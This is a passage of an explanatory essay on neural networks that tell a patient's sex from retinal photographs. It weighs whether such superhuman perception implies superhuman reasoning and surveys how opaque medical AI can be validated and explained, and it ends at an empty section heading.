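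The number of examples needed rises steeply as the cue gets weaker.

| True difference between the sexes (standard deviations) | People of each sex needed |
|---|---|
| 0.27, as for the number of vessel branches | 27 |
| 0.05 | 800 |
| 0.01 | 20,000 |
| 0.004 | 125,000 |

If the 3,306 Vancouver photographs had shown equal numbers of men and women, all different people, the weakest usable cue would have been about 0.035. For the 284,335 people whose data produced the 0.97 result, it would have been about 0.004. A real network needs many more examples than this calculation suggests, because it has to learn what to measure and how cues vary together, as with the ratio of red to total brightness in Yamashita's study.

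This explains how more data could reveal more cues, but it doesn't show that the larger networks use more of them. Training on the extra photographs may instead have helped them measure the same few cues reliably despite blur, glare and changes of camera. Either way, training can't extract more information about a patient's sex than the photograph contains, so the gain has a limit.

### General-purpose models on medical images

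All the networks in the table learned from photographs labelled by sex. Testing general-purpose multimodal models, which train on text and images of all kinds, can show whether the ability to identify sex also comes with broad competence. In *LMOD+*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 24 such models images of the eye and asked for the patient's sex, among other tasks. The images came from equal numbers of men and women, so guessing would score 50%.

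Of the 21 models with a result, 18 scored between 49.8% and 51.1%, and the other three scored zero. Ten of the 18 scored exactly 50%, which is what a model gets by giving the same answer every time. The three that scored zero almost certainly gave unusable answers, because a model that got every patient's sex wrong would be separating the sexes perfectly.

These results are weak evidence about what a more capable model could do. They come from models that are now old and were small, mostly between 2 and 13 billion parameters. GPT-4o, the most capable model in the study, has no result for sex. The models were also poor at tasks that ophthalmologists do routinely, so their poor results for sex don't show that sex is especially hard for them to identify. Their average accuracy at deciding whether an eye had a particular disease was 52%, where guessing would again give 50%.

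The images contained the information needed for at least some of these tasks. Qin and colleagues trained conventional networks on labelled images from the same collection, and accuracy was 83% for detecting glaucoma and 98% for grading holes in the macula. The team did not train a network to predict sex.

Qin and colleagues take the scores near 50% as a sign that the models have no detectable demographic bias. That goes too far, because a model's written answers may not reflect everything in its internal numbers. Yang and colleagues, for example, found information about race in CheXzero's internal numbers. Nobody examined the internal numbers of the models in *LMOD+*.

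There appears to be no published test of whether the frontier models of 2026 can tell sex from retinal photographs. In the closest study, *AI in Hand and Wrist Radiography* (March 2026), Güler, Kraus and colleagues showed X-rays of 50 broken wrists to five frontier models, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Baidu, and asked each model about every wrist five times. The models named the correct sex 43.6% to 64.4% of the time. Always answering "male" would have scored 56%, the share of patients who were men. With only 50 patients, the best model's score has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, so its lead over that baseline could be luck. The models' age estimates were off by 13 to 21 years on average.

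The models did no better at judging whether the break extended into the joint, which surgeons need to know. They were right 51.6% to 55.6% of the time, while always giving the more common answer would have scored 62%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 usually gave the same answer on all five attempts, yet only 52.4% of its answers were correct, so averaging repeated attempts would not have helped much. Every X-ray in the study showed a fracture, so a program that always answered "fracture" would have detected 100% of them, compared with 99.6% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

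Unlike Güler's study, *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (September 2025) compared models with radiologists, using 50 difficult cases from several kinds of scan. Board-certified radiologists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of the five frontier models tested, 30%. Newer models may have narrowed the gap.

General-purpose models have also performed worse than specialised networks. In *Atlas-Assisted Bone Age Estimation from Hand–Wrist Radiographs Using Multimodal Large Language Models*, ChatGPT-5 was the best of four models at judging the maturity of children's bones, but it was less precise than experienced radiologists and specialised networks. *Exploring AI's Potential in Papilledema Diagnosis to Support Dermatological Treatment Decisions* reports that GPT-4o, an older model, was worse at recognising swollen optic discs than both ophthalmologists and a specialised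 network.

These tests all cover things that doctors can do, so they can't show whether a general-purpose model could detect something that doctors miss. They do show that the models tested, despite their strong general ability, could not yet read medical images as well as experts. The models in *LMOD+* identified sex about as well as the ophthalmologists did before their lesson.

### Models trained broadly on medical images

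A foundation model is a network trained on a very large dataset so that researchers can adapt it to many tasks. A retinal foundation model, such as RETFound, has processed far more retinal images than any general model, so we might expect it to have learned more about retinas.

Restrepo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS*, tested this with ten collections of fundus photographs and three diagnoses: any diabetic damage to the retina, damage severe enough to refer, and signs of glaucoma. They left each network's weights unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Networks trained on general images reached an average AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.67 for those trained on retinal images. The gap was widest for mobile phone photographs, which suggests that the retinal networks were fitted too closely to images from conventional cameras, though the patients in that collection also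 differed.

Multimodal models showed the opposite pattern. Without any task-specific training examples, those adapted to medicine averaged 0.80 and the general ones 0.66. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that no type of model was consistently best.

Retinal networks can still be a good starting point for further training, despite their low scores. Trofimova and colleagues retrained RETFound on photographs labelled with age, and its average error of 2.85 years was among the lowest for any retinal network. Restrepo and colleagues did not test whether the networks could predict sex, although some of their collections recorded it.

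Another retinal model, ReVision, can identify eye diseases without further training. *Native Intelligence Emerges from Large-Scale Clinical Practice* (2025) reports tests on photographs from a handheld smartphone-based camera, images made with a fluorescent dye and very wide views of the retina. Clinicians made a diagnosis on their own, then reconsidered it after seeing the five diseases the model rated most likely. This breadth is useful, but doctors already recognise the diseases the model identifies.

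The claims for Percival, a model for CT scans, go further. According to Penn Medicine's press release *AI model can uncover unseen health issues in CT scans* (2026), Percival was trained on roughly 400,000 scans from about 50,000 patients and can detect conditions other than those the scan was ordered for. It found traces of chronic kidney disease and of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and identified pancreatic cancer, cirrhosis and bacterial pneumonia more reliably than another program, TotalSegmentator.

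The press release mentions risks that might have "gone unnoticed by human eyes" but includes no comparison with radiologists. Radiologists routinely recognise cirrhosis and pneumonia on CT scans, though they may not look for them when a scan has another purpose. So far, the evidence that Percival can check a scan for many conditions at once is stronger than the evidence that it detects anything an expert could not.

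### A network trained to recognise individual eyes

A network can process an enormous number of retinas and still be poor at predicting sex. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, wanted to catch photographs filed under the wrong patient. They trained a network on 227,004 photographs of 21,851 eyes from the Rotterdam Study. It turns each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, and part of its training pushes the lists towards satisfying

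distance between two photographs of the same eye + margin < distance to a photograph of a different eye.

For new photographs from the Rotterdam Study, the network ranked the correct eye first out of about 4,400 in 99.7% of cases. It also ranked the correct eye first in 97.2% of cases in UK Biobank and 97.6% in an American study, neither of which supplied training data. No one could come close to this by searching through thousands of pictures. But when experts compared photographs the network had flagged as misfiled with others of the same patient, they reported little difficulty in judging the match if the anatomy was visible, so the network's advantage is mainly speed and not perception.

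Vargas Quiros and colleagues then tested what else the 512 numbers contained, by training simple classifiers on roughly 4,000 eyes or fewer.

| Predicted from the identity network's output | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.93 |
| Type of camera | 0.78 |
| Age, by decade | 0.75 |
| Age-related macular degeneration | 0.74 |
| Sex | 0.70 |
| Smoking | 0.63 |

The ethnicity result may reflect retinal pigment, which stays stable and so helps to recognise an eye. The result is also uncertain, because about 97% of the participants were European, leaving only about 40 others in the test.

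Sex is just as stable, but it helps little in recognising an eye. Picking one eye out of 4,400 takes about twelve halvings of the list, and knowing the person's sex provides only one. Training also concentrated on comparing each photograph with the most similar-looking photographs of other eyes. If those were often from people of the same sex, detecting sex would have helped the network even less.

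Delavari's networks, which were first trained on everyday pictures, also reached about 0.70 with a similar number of photographs labelled by sex. So training on 227,004 retinas for another purpose seems to have done little to reduce the number of sex labels needed. The comparison isn't quite fair to the identity network, because Vargas Quiros and colleagues left its weights unchanged while Delavari and colleagues retrained theirs.

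On present evidence, predictions of sex have improved with scale mainly because networks were trained on more labelled examples. The extra examples probably let networks use fainter cues, though nobody has shown this directly. Broader training has produced models that handle many diseases at once, and it could still make it easier for a model to learn to predict sex. Researchers could test this by training a frontier multimodal model on about 3,000 retinal photographs labelled by sex. If it scored well above 0.75 on new patients, its general ability would have made up for having fewer labels.

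## The argument from superhuman perception to superhuman thinking

The network that tells a patient's sex from the retina is famous mainly because people take it as a sign of what machines will do elsewhere. If a network can see what specialists can't, perhaps another could reason about chemistry or economics better than any scientist. Written out step by step, the argument goes like this:

1. Networks read facts from medical images that experts cannot.
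2. Experts who had the same examples and feedback still could not read them.
3. So the human level is no ceiling for perception.
4. What lifted the networks above it (more examples, and more cues weighed at once) is not peculiar to perception.
5. So researchers can scale reasoning and science past the human level too.

Steps 3 and 5 are conclusions, so the argument depends on whether steps 1, 2 and 4 are true and whether step 5 follows from them. None of the writers below makes the whole argument in this form. Those who start from retinal images mostly stop at step 3, and the most careful case for steps 4 and 5 rests on research about firefighters, forecasters and chess players.

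### What people have concluded from the retina

In *Artificial Intelligence is Alien Intelligence*, a short 2018 post on the blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Alex Tabarrok compares AI to an alien who arrives on Earth and tells people a scientific fact that no human knew. His example is that neural networks can identify a person's sex from retinal images, where nobody had thought to look for it. He does not predict that machines will out-think people in general.

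Comparing the network to an alien gives it too much credit. An alien who volunteered a fact could presumably explain it. Here, researchers chose sex as a label, trained the network to predict it and measured the result. The predictions came with no explanation, and years later people were still forming hypotheses and counting vessel branches to find out what differs between the sexes.

Some eye doctors draw a stronger conclusion from AI's ability to tell a patient's sex from the retina. An essayist for the American Academy of Ophthalmology, recalling that ophthalmologists used to deny any difference between the healthy retinas of men and women, concludes that AI now does "what humans could never do". "Never" is too strong, because ophthalmologists could tell the sexes apart in two pairs out of three after a fifteen-minute lesson. Sadun, an ophthalmologist who would expect to be right only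 half the time, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) that AI can "do things we can't do". He added that the patients must be past puberty and that the method fails in eyes with a lot of macular degeneration.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, Sotala (2017) treats intelligence as the ability to learn, from as little data as possible, which actions will achieve a goal. He examines what makes human experts good at this and argues that AI could do substantially better through better pattern recognition and larger simulations of what might happen next. He adds that nobody can rule out this happening fairly quickly. An early draft (2016) made the bolder claim that AI systems could plausibly become dominant within days or weeks, which is missing from the abstract of the reviewed version.

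### Whether the experts had the same chance

Step 1 is true of identifying sex from retinal images, if "cannot" means "cannot without training". It is less secure for race, where part of the signal may come from how staff took the X-ray, and for autism, where nearly all of the signal may come from how staff took the image.

Step 2 has much weaker support, because nobody has made the comparison it describes. The network that scored 0.97 learned from 1.78 million labelled photographs, while the ophthalmologists who scored at chance had learned from none. After a short lesson and 100 photographs with feedback, they did about as well as networks trained on two or three thousand photographs. They may have learned more from each photograph than the networks did, although the lesson gave them a head start.

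(The abstract of that study, which Bownds (2023), in *Using AI to find retinal biomarkers for patient sex*, quotes, puts the ophthalmologists' improvement at d = 2.63. This looks like the large network's d′ of 2.66, but it is a different measure. It compares people's gain with the spread of their scores, and doesn't mean that they caught up with the network.)

*Phronesis of AI in radiology* (2018) proposes that researchers who want to claim human or superhuman performance should put as much effort into improving the performance of the human participants as into tuning the model. Studies that compare a heavily trained network with doctors who weren't trained for the task break this rule. One example is the brain-tumour study in which radiologists judged scans made without contrast agent.

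Following the rule strictly might be feasible. The students who learned to spot hip fractures needed only about three seconds per image. At that pace, someone could go through all 1.78 million photographs in about 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work. Step 2 is a guess because nobody knows whether that person would stop improving after the first week or end up far above 66%.

Go may be a better starting point for the argument. Sotala uses the example of AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol with moves that watching professionals considered creative, and attributes much of its strength to its ability to recognise which patterns on the board predict victory. Professional Go players practise for years and find out after every game whether they won, which is the kind of feedback that ophthalmologists lacked, so a lack of training can't explain Lee's defeat. However,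 AlphaGo had learned from many more games than a person can play, so the program and the human players hadn't strictly learned from the same examples either.

### Whose level the machine exceeds

"The human level" in step 3 could mean what experts can do today, what they could do after the best possible training, or what a human brain could ever do. The retinal result shows only that a machine can outperform today's experts. This is not very surprising, because the experts improved so much in 15 minutes.

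The older experiments with faint patterns give better evidence about the limits of human vision. People in these experiments fall far short of the ideal observer, so a short program that carries out the ideal calculation would beat everybody. Step 3 is therefore true, and it doesn't depend on step 2. It requires only that a machine outperform every person at one visual task.

### Why practice might help with reasoning too

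Step 4 would fail if seeing and thinking had little in common. Sotala believes they have more in common than that, based on research on how experts make decisions. Novices work through a problem bit by bit, while experts usually recognise the kind of situation they are in and know what to do.

He retells a case from the psychologist Gary Klein. A fire lieutenant's crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire with little effect. The room was hotter than the lieutenant expected, and too quiet for so hot a fire. He ordered everyone out, and the floor where they had been standing collapsed. The fire was in a basement he didn't know about. The lieutenant at first attributed his decision to extrasensory perception, and identified the cues he had responded to only when he was interviewed. Radiologists who sense that a mammogram is abnormal before they find anything in it are doing something similar.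 If much expert judgement is pattern recognition of this kind, a machine that recognises patterns better might also judge better.

Experts also imagine how a situation will develop. According to Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, perhaps because working memory can't hold more. Computer simulations can have tens of thousands of variables. Sotala thinks a machine that recognised the relevant patterns and combined them on that scale could predict events that people can't.

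His evidence that better simulation pays off comes from the Good Judgment Project, a tournament in which volunteers forecast world events. The project scored them on their errors. For a yes-or-no question, the score is

Brier score = 2(1 − p)²,

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.5. In the first year, the best participants, called superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. To get those scores with the same p on every question, a forecaster would have to give the right answer a probability of about 65% and 57% respectively. Superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

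This supports step 4 less than it appears to. The superforecasters were people, so their success shows only that forecasting can exceed the ordinary human level. Sotala also thinks they probably didn't consider vastly more factors than the others did. He finds this encouraging because it suggests that considering slightly more factors could improve forecasts a lot. But the superforecasters may have done better because they knew which factors mattered, in which case a machine's ability to handle thousands of variables would add little. Even for the retina, it is only an inference that the large networks did better by weighing more cues.

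### Where the answers come from

Labels are a bigger problem for step 4. Every photograph in the retinal study came with the patient's recorded sex, which is almost always correct and takes no extra work to collect. Reasoning rarely comes with anything comparable. There is no set of correct answers for checking a historian's explanation of a war, and it may take decades to find out whether a theory about the cause of a disease is right.

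Sotala makes much the same point about people. He reproduces the psychologist James Shanteau's list of professions whose members perform well or badly as experts. Weather forecasters, livestock judges and chess masters perform well, while clinical psychologists, court judges, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts perform badly. A weather forecaster makes the same kind of prediction every day and soon learns whether it was right. An intelligence analyst may never find out, and her next case may be nothing like the last.

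Sotala applies this to machines in a footnote to his paper. He writes that fields with objective standards of success were the easiest for the AI methods of 2017, and basically the only ones those methods could truly master. He adds, half jokingly, that general intelligence isn't the most important thing in such fields. Predicting recorded sex has a clearly objective standard of success, so his remark is awkward for anyone who wants to treat the retinal network as a step towards general intelligence.

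A cue must be stronger than about √(2/n) to stand out among n examples of each answer. Suppose a historian wants to predict which political crises end in revolution and has 25 well-documented cases of each outcome. The weakest usable cue is then about 0.28, so even a difference as large as the one in vessel branches (0.27) would be indistinguishable from noise. A larger network wouldn't help because there would still be too few cases, so it would need knowledge from another source.

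Machines can get around the shortage of labelled examples in some fields. AlphaGo played against itself, and the rules of Go determined who won, so it could generate as many labelled examples as it needed. Mathematics has something similar in programs that check proofs. Sotala observed in 2017 that these programs can identify which steps are valid but not which are worth taking. He suggested that neural networks could supply the intuition for choosing steps, and that the combination might eventually surpass human mathematicians.

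Sotala also points out that learners can get feedback from records. Chess players improve by studying a grandmaster's published game, guessing each move and then looking it up. A machine could do the same with the many human conversations stored online. Language models learn in roughly this way, by predicting the next word of existing text, so every word serves as a label.

But these labels record what people wrote, so a model that learns only to predict them is limited in the same way as a network trained to match radiologists' opinions. To go beyond people, it needs answers that don't depend on them, such as a later diagnosis, a proof that passes a checker or an experiment that works. Step 4 is plausible for subjects that supply many such answers quickly. For other kinds of reasoning, it is mostly a hope unless skill learned on checkable problems carries over.

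### Dogs, telescopes and calculators

Many animals and programs outperform people at some task, and nobody concludes that they will soon outperform people at everything. A dog can follow a scent that its owner can't smell. Kevin Kelly's *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (The Technium, 2017) gives the example of squirrels, which remember where they buried several thousand acorns. Pigeons learned to pick out chest CT scans that contained a nodule, but no one infers that they could do science. Even the one-line program that sorts CT scans by whether a pixel's value is odd or even beats every radiologist at that task.

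These examples differ in ways that affect what they imply about thinking.

| What outperforms people | Source of its advantage | Same information as the person? | Where its method came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telescope | Collects more light | No | Designers |
| Dog following a scent | More sensitive nose | No | Evolution |
| Squirrel finding acorns | Memory for places | Roughly | Evolution |
| Calculator | Speed and exactness | Yes | Programmers |
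| AlphaGo | Judging positions and searching ahead | Yes | Mostly learned from games |
| Retinal network | Combining features of a photograph | Roughly | Learned from labels |

The retinal network works from about the same photograph as the doctor but gets more out of it. This makes a telescope a poor comparison, because a telescope gives the astronomer light that would never have reached her eye. A calculator also works from the same information as its user, but it follows rules of arithmetic that people already knew and built in. The network found a previously unknown rule for telling men's retinas from women's, and finding such a rule is closer to what people mean by judgement.

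The retinal network still makes only a single judgement. It can't tell a man's face from a woman's, let alone explain why their retinas differ. Like the dog and the calculator, it is good at one thing, and this narrowness is the weakest point in the step from 3 to 5.

The retinal network is a counterexample to the idea that a machine which learns from data people collected and labelled can never know more than those people do. Its labels came from patients' records, and no doctor could have supplied them by looking. AlphaGo is another counterexample, so anyone who still believes that reasoning must stop at the human level needs a different argument. Such cases are usually cited against the broader claim that nothing can exceed the human level. One clear case is enough to refute that claim, but bats and calculators did so long ago, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in his book *Superintelligence*.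 Neither the retinal network nor AlphaGo indicates how far above people a machine could go, or in how many subjects.

### How much room there is above people

Kelly doubts that intelligence can go far beyond the human level. He argues that every physical quantity has a limit, so intelligence probably has one too, and he asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" In telling sex from retinal photographs, trained people got 66% of pairs right and the best network had an AUC of 0.97, so people with that much training are far below the maximum. The task does have a maximum, because no system can extract more information than the photograph contains. Kelly may be right that every ability has a limit, but that limit can be far above the human level.

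For intelligence more broadly, Sotala argues that it would be a strange coincidence if the maximum were at the human level. The size of the birth canal limits the size of the brain, the body can supply only so much energy, and nerve signals are slow and unreliable. These limits are unrelated to the point at which extra intelligence stops being useful.

He also cites a long-running American study of exceptionally talented young people. Among those in the top 1% of ability, the top quarter were later more likely than the bottom quarter to earn a doctorate (32% against 20%) and to get tenure at a leading university (3% against 0.4%). So greater ability seems to keep helping even near the top of the human range. But this is an association, and better opportunities could explain some of it. The study also included only people, so it can't show what happens beyond the human range.

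In Nautilus' *Don't Worry, Smart Machines Will Take Us With Them*, the physicist Stephen Hsu uses genetics to estimate how far cognitive ability could rise above the current human level. Thousands of genes affect it slightly, and he reckons that improving all of them at once would raise it by very roughly 100 standard deviations. A simple model gives a figure of that size. If n genes have equal and independent effects, and half of all copies in the population are the better version, someone with only the better versions would be √(2n) standard deviations above average, which is 100 for 5,000 genes. But this assumes that the effects keep adding up far beyond anything ever observed. The calculation for weak cues in the retina made a similar assumption, and even a small correlation between those cues put a low limit on their total.

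The unpredictability of the world also limits what greater ability can achieve. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small measurement errors grow exponentially. If they double every two days, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for two more days, and gaining twenty days requires cutting the error by a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. Some critics of superintelligence conclude that extra intelligence soon stops helping. Sotala accepts that such limits are real but sees no reason to think that people are close to them. How predictable a subject looks depends partly on who is studying it. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists had a good theory.

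### Whether ability has a single scale

Kelly argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so there is no single scale on which AI could move "past the human level." He says nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a squirrel and an octopus from dullest to brightest. He therefore calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept and prefers to think of AI as an alien intelligence, valuable mainly because it thinks differently.

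Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, develop a similar view in more detail. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and consider it more general the wider the range of goals and environments. There are countless possible goals and no neutral way to decide how much each should count, which undermines a single ranking. For example, suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in vision, and another scores 50 and 80. The second is ahead by 65 to 60 if both subjects count equally, but the first is ahead by 72 to 59 if mathematics counts for 70% of the total.

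Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and expect AI to be "strange", meaning that it will combine superhuman ability at some tasks with mistakes that few people would make. One of their examples is image classifiers, which can misidentify a picture after researchers alter it too slightly for anyone to see. They prefer the explanation of Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who found that networks respond consistently to features of the image that people can't see. Many critics instead take these errors as proof that the network understands nothing. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, the sensitivity that causes the errors may be related to the sensitivity that lets networks identify a person's sex from an image of the retina.

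Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude from this that neither sceptics nor enthusiasts can treat a single absurd mistake or brilliant result as evidence of whether a system has general intelligence. By this rule, evidence from medical images alone can't justify moving from step 3 to step 5.

The idea of superhuman intelligence still has meaning on their view. A third system that scored 95 in mathematics and 85 in vision would be ahead of the other two however much each subject counted. Likewise, a machine that beat people at nearly everything would exceed them without anyone having to agree on a scale. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence requires no more than this, since it refers to an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest".

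Kelly's separate reason for doubting that such a machine will exist is that engineers always face trade-offs, so a mind that does everything can't do each thing as well as a specialist. This is persuasive when resources are fixed, but a data centre can use vastly more power than a brain. A general system could therefore be worse than the best specialised program at every task and still better than a person. It could also pass an image to a specialised network and use the answer. Chilson and Schwitzgebel predict, more cautiously, that people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines are built differently. Only tests on many kinds of task can settle whether that prediction is right.

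### Tests of reasoning in 2026

General-purpose models now score highly on several difficult tests of reasoning. This is evidence for step 5 that doesn't depend on medical images.

One of the tests is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of the problems when the test came out in July 2025. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch AI had corrected many problems and dropped a few by then, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections could explain only part of the rise.

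ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how to succeed in unfamiliar puzzle environments, all of which people can solve. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software for comparing models. The best score in March was about 0.5%. With software features that OpenAI designed, Astra scored 99.9%.

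Neither result quite shows reasoning beyond the human level. The specialists who wrote the mathematics problems knew the answers, so a high score means the model can match many specialists in their own fields. Almost no mathematician could do that alone, so the model's breadth is superhuman even if its answer to each problem is not. On ARC-AGI-3, a perfect score would only equal what people can do. But the results weaken the objection that machines beat people only at one narrow task, because the same model did well on both tests.

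Both tests have exact answers, so they provide little evidence about reasoning that nobody can mark. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested something closer to ordinary science by giving agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is only two cases, and Astra is a newer model, but the failures fit the label objection because they came on work whose quality experts have to judge.

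The evidence for superhuman perception and the evidence for strong reasoning have also come from different models so far. The retinal network can't do arithmetic, and the five frontier models that researchers tested on wrist X-rays in early 2026 read them poorly. Astra came out months after that study and may do better.

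## How to check a judgement whose basis nobody can see

Researchers can check whether a network correctly tells men's retinas from women's without knowing how it does so, because the patients' records give their sex independently of the photographs.

Many medical datasets have no independent answer of this kind. A panel of experts reads each image and the majority opinion becomes the label, so a network's score measures only how often it agrees with the panel.

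### When the answer key contains mistakes

Suppose a panel sorts 1,000 chest X-rays into "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" and gets 100 of them wrong. If we then grade networks against the panel's labels, a perfect network would score 90%, while a network that gave the same answers as the panel would score 100% despite getting 100 X-rays wrong.

Comparing the network with a second panel may not reveal the problem. Suppose the second panel also gets 100 X-rays wrong. If the two panels' mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about ten of the same X-rays, and the second panel would score 82%, well below the perfect network's 90%. But doctors have similar training and tend to find the same images hard. If the panels shared 60 of their mistakes, they would disagree on only 80 X-rays, and the second panel would score 92%, seeming to beat the network even though the network made no mistakes.

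The remedy can take fairly little work. When the panel and the network agree, they are both right or both wrong, so only their disagreements affect which of them is more accurate. Researchers could look for independent evidence, such as a laboratory test or the patient's later history, for only the 100 patients on whom they disagree. Asking another specialist to look at the same image, as the aneurysm study did, would not be enough if specialists cannot see the sign.

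### Abilities that experts cannot mark

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that tests based on human judgement will hide superhuman ability in many fields. By "superhuman" he means far better than the best people. In 1970, he writes, grandmasters could have graded chess programs' moves, and their grades would have ranked the programs well for decades. By the late 1990s the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have been meaningless.

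Chess avoided this problem because programs can play each other and the rules decide who wins. Such contests showed that programs pulled far ahead of the best players only about a decade after IBM's Deep Blue computer beat the world champion in 1997. Most fields have no contest like this. Even a test with exact answers can't show whether the machine is better than the best people once both get full marks.

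Manheim gives the example of a cancer that a program can detect on a scan but no human can see. The test would count the detection as a false alarm, making the program look worse than the doctors. The patient's later diagnosis would correct the record. Researchers who studied pancreatic cancer on scans read as normal took their labels from later diagnoses, so Manheim is too pessimistic in thinking it unlikely that anyone would check.

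His argument is stronger for treatment. If a program recommends a drug that doctors believe is harmful, they will refuse to prescribe it, and nobody will learn what the drug would have done. A randomised trial could show whether the program was right, but only if doctors agreed to give some patients a treatment they thought was wrong.

The essay *Superhuman isn't well specified* groups radiological diagnosis with chess, as easier to measure than persuasion. That is true when the test is scored against the patient's known outcome. When radiologists mark the test themselves, they are in the same position as the grandmasters grading moves. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* points to tasks on which scores can keep rising past the human level, such as making numerical programs run faster. The nearest medical equivalents are tests scored against outcomes such as survival, where doctors' own ability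 does not limit the score.

### Whether doctors need a reason

Even when good tests have shown a network to be accurate, a doctor must still decide whether to act on its answer for one patient when she can't see what the answer depends on. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argued that current explanation methods give her false reassurance, and that validation should be the main reason to trust the network.

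Some critics object to heat maps, such as saliency maps, because the doctor has to guess what mattered in the marked region and usually assumes it was whatever she would have looked for (Holm 2023, *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*). They would rather see tests "across as many diverse and distinct populations as possible", with evidence that patients do better and that no group is disadvantaged. They compare networks to drugs, because doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody knows once randomised trials have shown that they work.

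Babic and colleagues made a related criticism in *Science* in 2021. According to Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, they called what people gain from after-the-fact explanations "ersatz understanding", because the explanations may have little to do with how the network reached its answer.

Holm defends explanations of networks by comparing them to the simplified models scientists use. The ideal gas law is not strictly true of any real gas, but it helps people understand how gases behave. A simplified account of a network could be useful in the same way, though he accepts that nobody has yet produced one that meets the standard of a good scientific model.

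Holm's main argument concerns the patient in a case borrowed from Bjerring and Busch. An opaque program recommends that a woman with breast cancer have both breasts removed. Her doctor can tell her that the program is usually right, but not why it recommends this operation over the alternatives, so she and her doctor cannot properly weigh the decision together. Holm accepts that validation alone may be enough for some other medical decisions.

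The case is persuasive, but the woman partly needs to know how similar patients fared after each treatment, and validation can provide that. An explanation matters more if she differs from the patients in the trials. If the program relied on a feature that means something else in her case, an explanation could reveal that its general record doesn't apply to her.

Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that medicine need not choose between validation and explanation. They want thorough testing in every case, with explanations as an extra safeguard. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients often differ from those doctors treat. Developers could use explanations to discard an implausible model before a trial. This can work for gross faults, since heat maps sometimes highlight surgical staples or pen marks, according to *Explainability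 and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*.

Explanations are also easier to judge when a program uses a patient's records. If the explanation is a high glucose level, the doctor knows what that means. Cinà and colleagues concede that a highlighted patch of an image has no such clear meaning. When the program relies on a sign that experts cannot see, the highlight doesn't help the doctor check its judgement, because she can find nothing in the region to assess.

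### What happened when clinicians saw explanations

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether heat maps help clinicians recognise bad advice. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed the causes of respiratory failure from real X-ray cases. On their own, they were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate program raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map came with it.

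Deliberately biased programs lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points. One of them gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The maps did not help clinicians recover from the bad advice, though the bias should have been easy to notice, because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs and the maps highlighted areas outside them.

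Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated AI explanations. Trust rose in 24 of the 33 studies that measured it directly, and decisions improved in 23 of 34. Higher trust is useful only if clinicians trust correct answers more than wrong ones, and only six studies explicitly tested whether explanations protect clinicians from wrong answers. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86% of the answers that researchers had deliberately made wrong.

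Some of the improvement in decisions comes from the program's answer rather than the explanation. In one of the better studies, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the program's answer, and 88.5% with both the answer and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, mostly because the others included so few clinicians.

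The maps are often poor. On chest X-rays, they were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease, according to Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time*. *A Comprehensive Review of Artificial Intelligence for Brain Tumor Analysis* reports that maps from untrained networks with random weights can look much like maps from trained ones.

The evidence so far supports Ghassemi and her colleagues about heat maps, but it doesn't rule out better kinds of explanation. Delavari's fifteen-minute lesson, for instance, taught people signs they could look for themselves, which a coloured region doesn't do. Until such lessons exist for other tasks, we have to rely on tests to decide whether to trust a network. The brain tumour review recommends tests at outside hospitals, trials in everyday work, a way for the program to flag its own uncertain answers,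 and a check of calibration. In a well-calibrated program, about 20% of the patients assigned a 20% risk turn out to have the disease.

### A flag on a scan that looks normal

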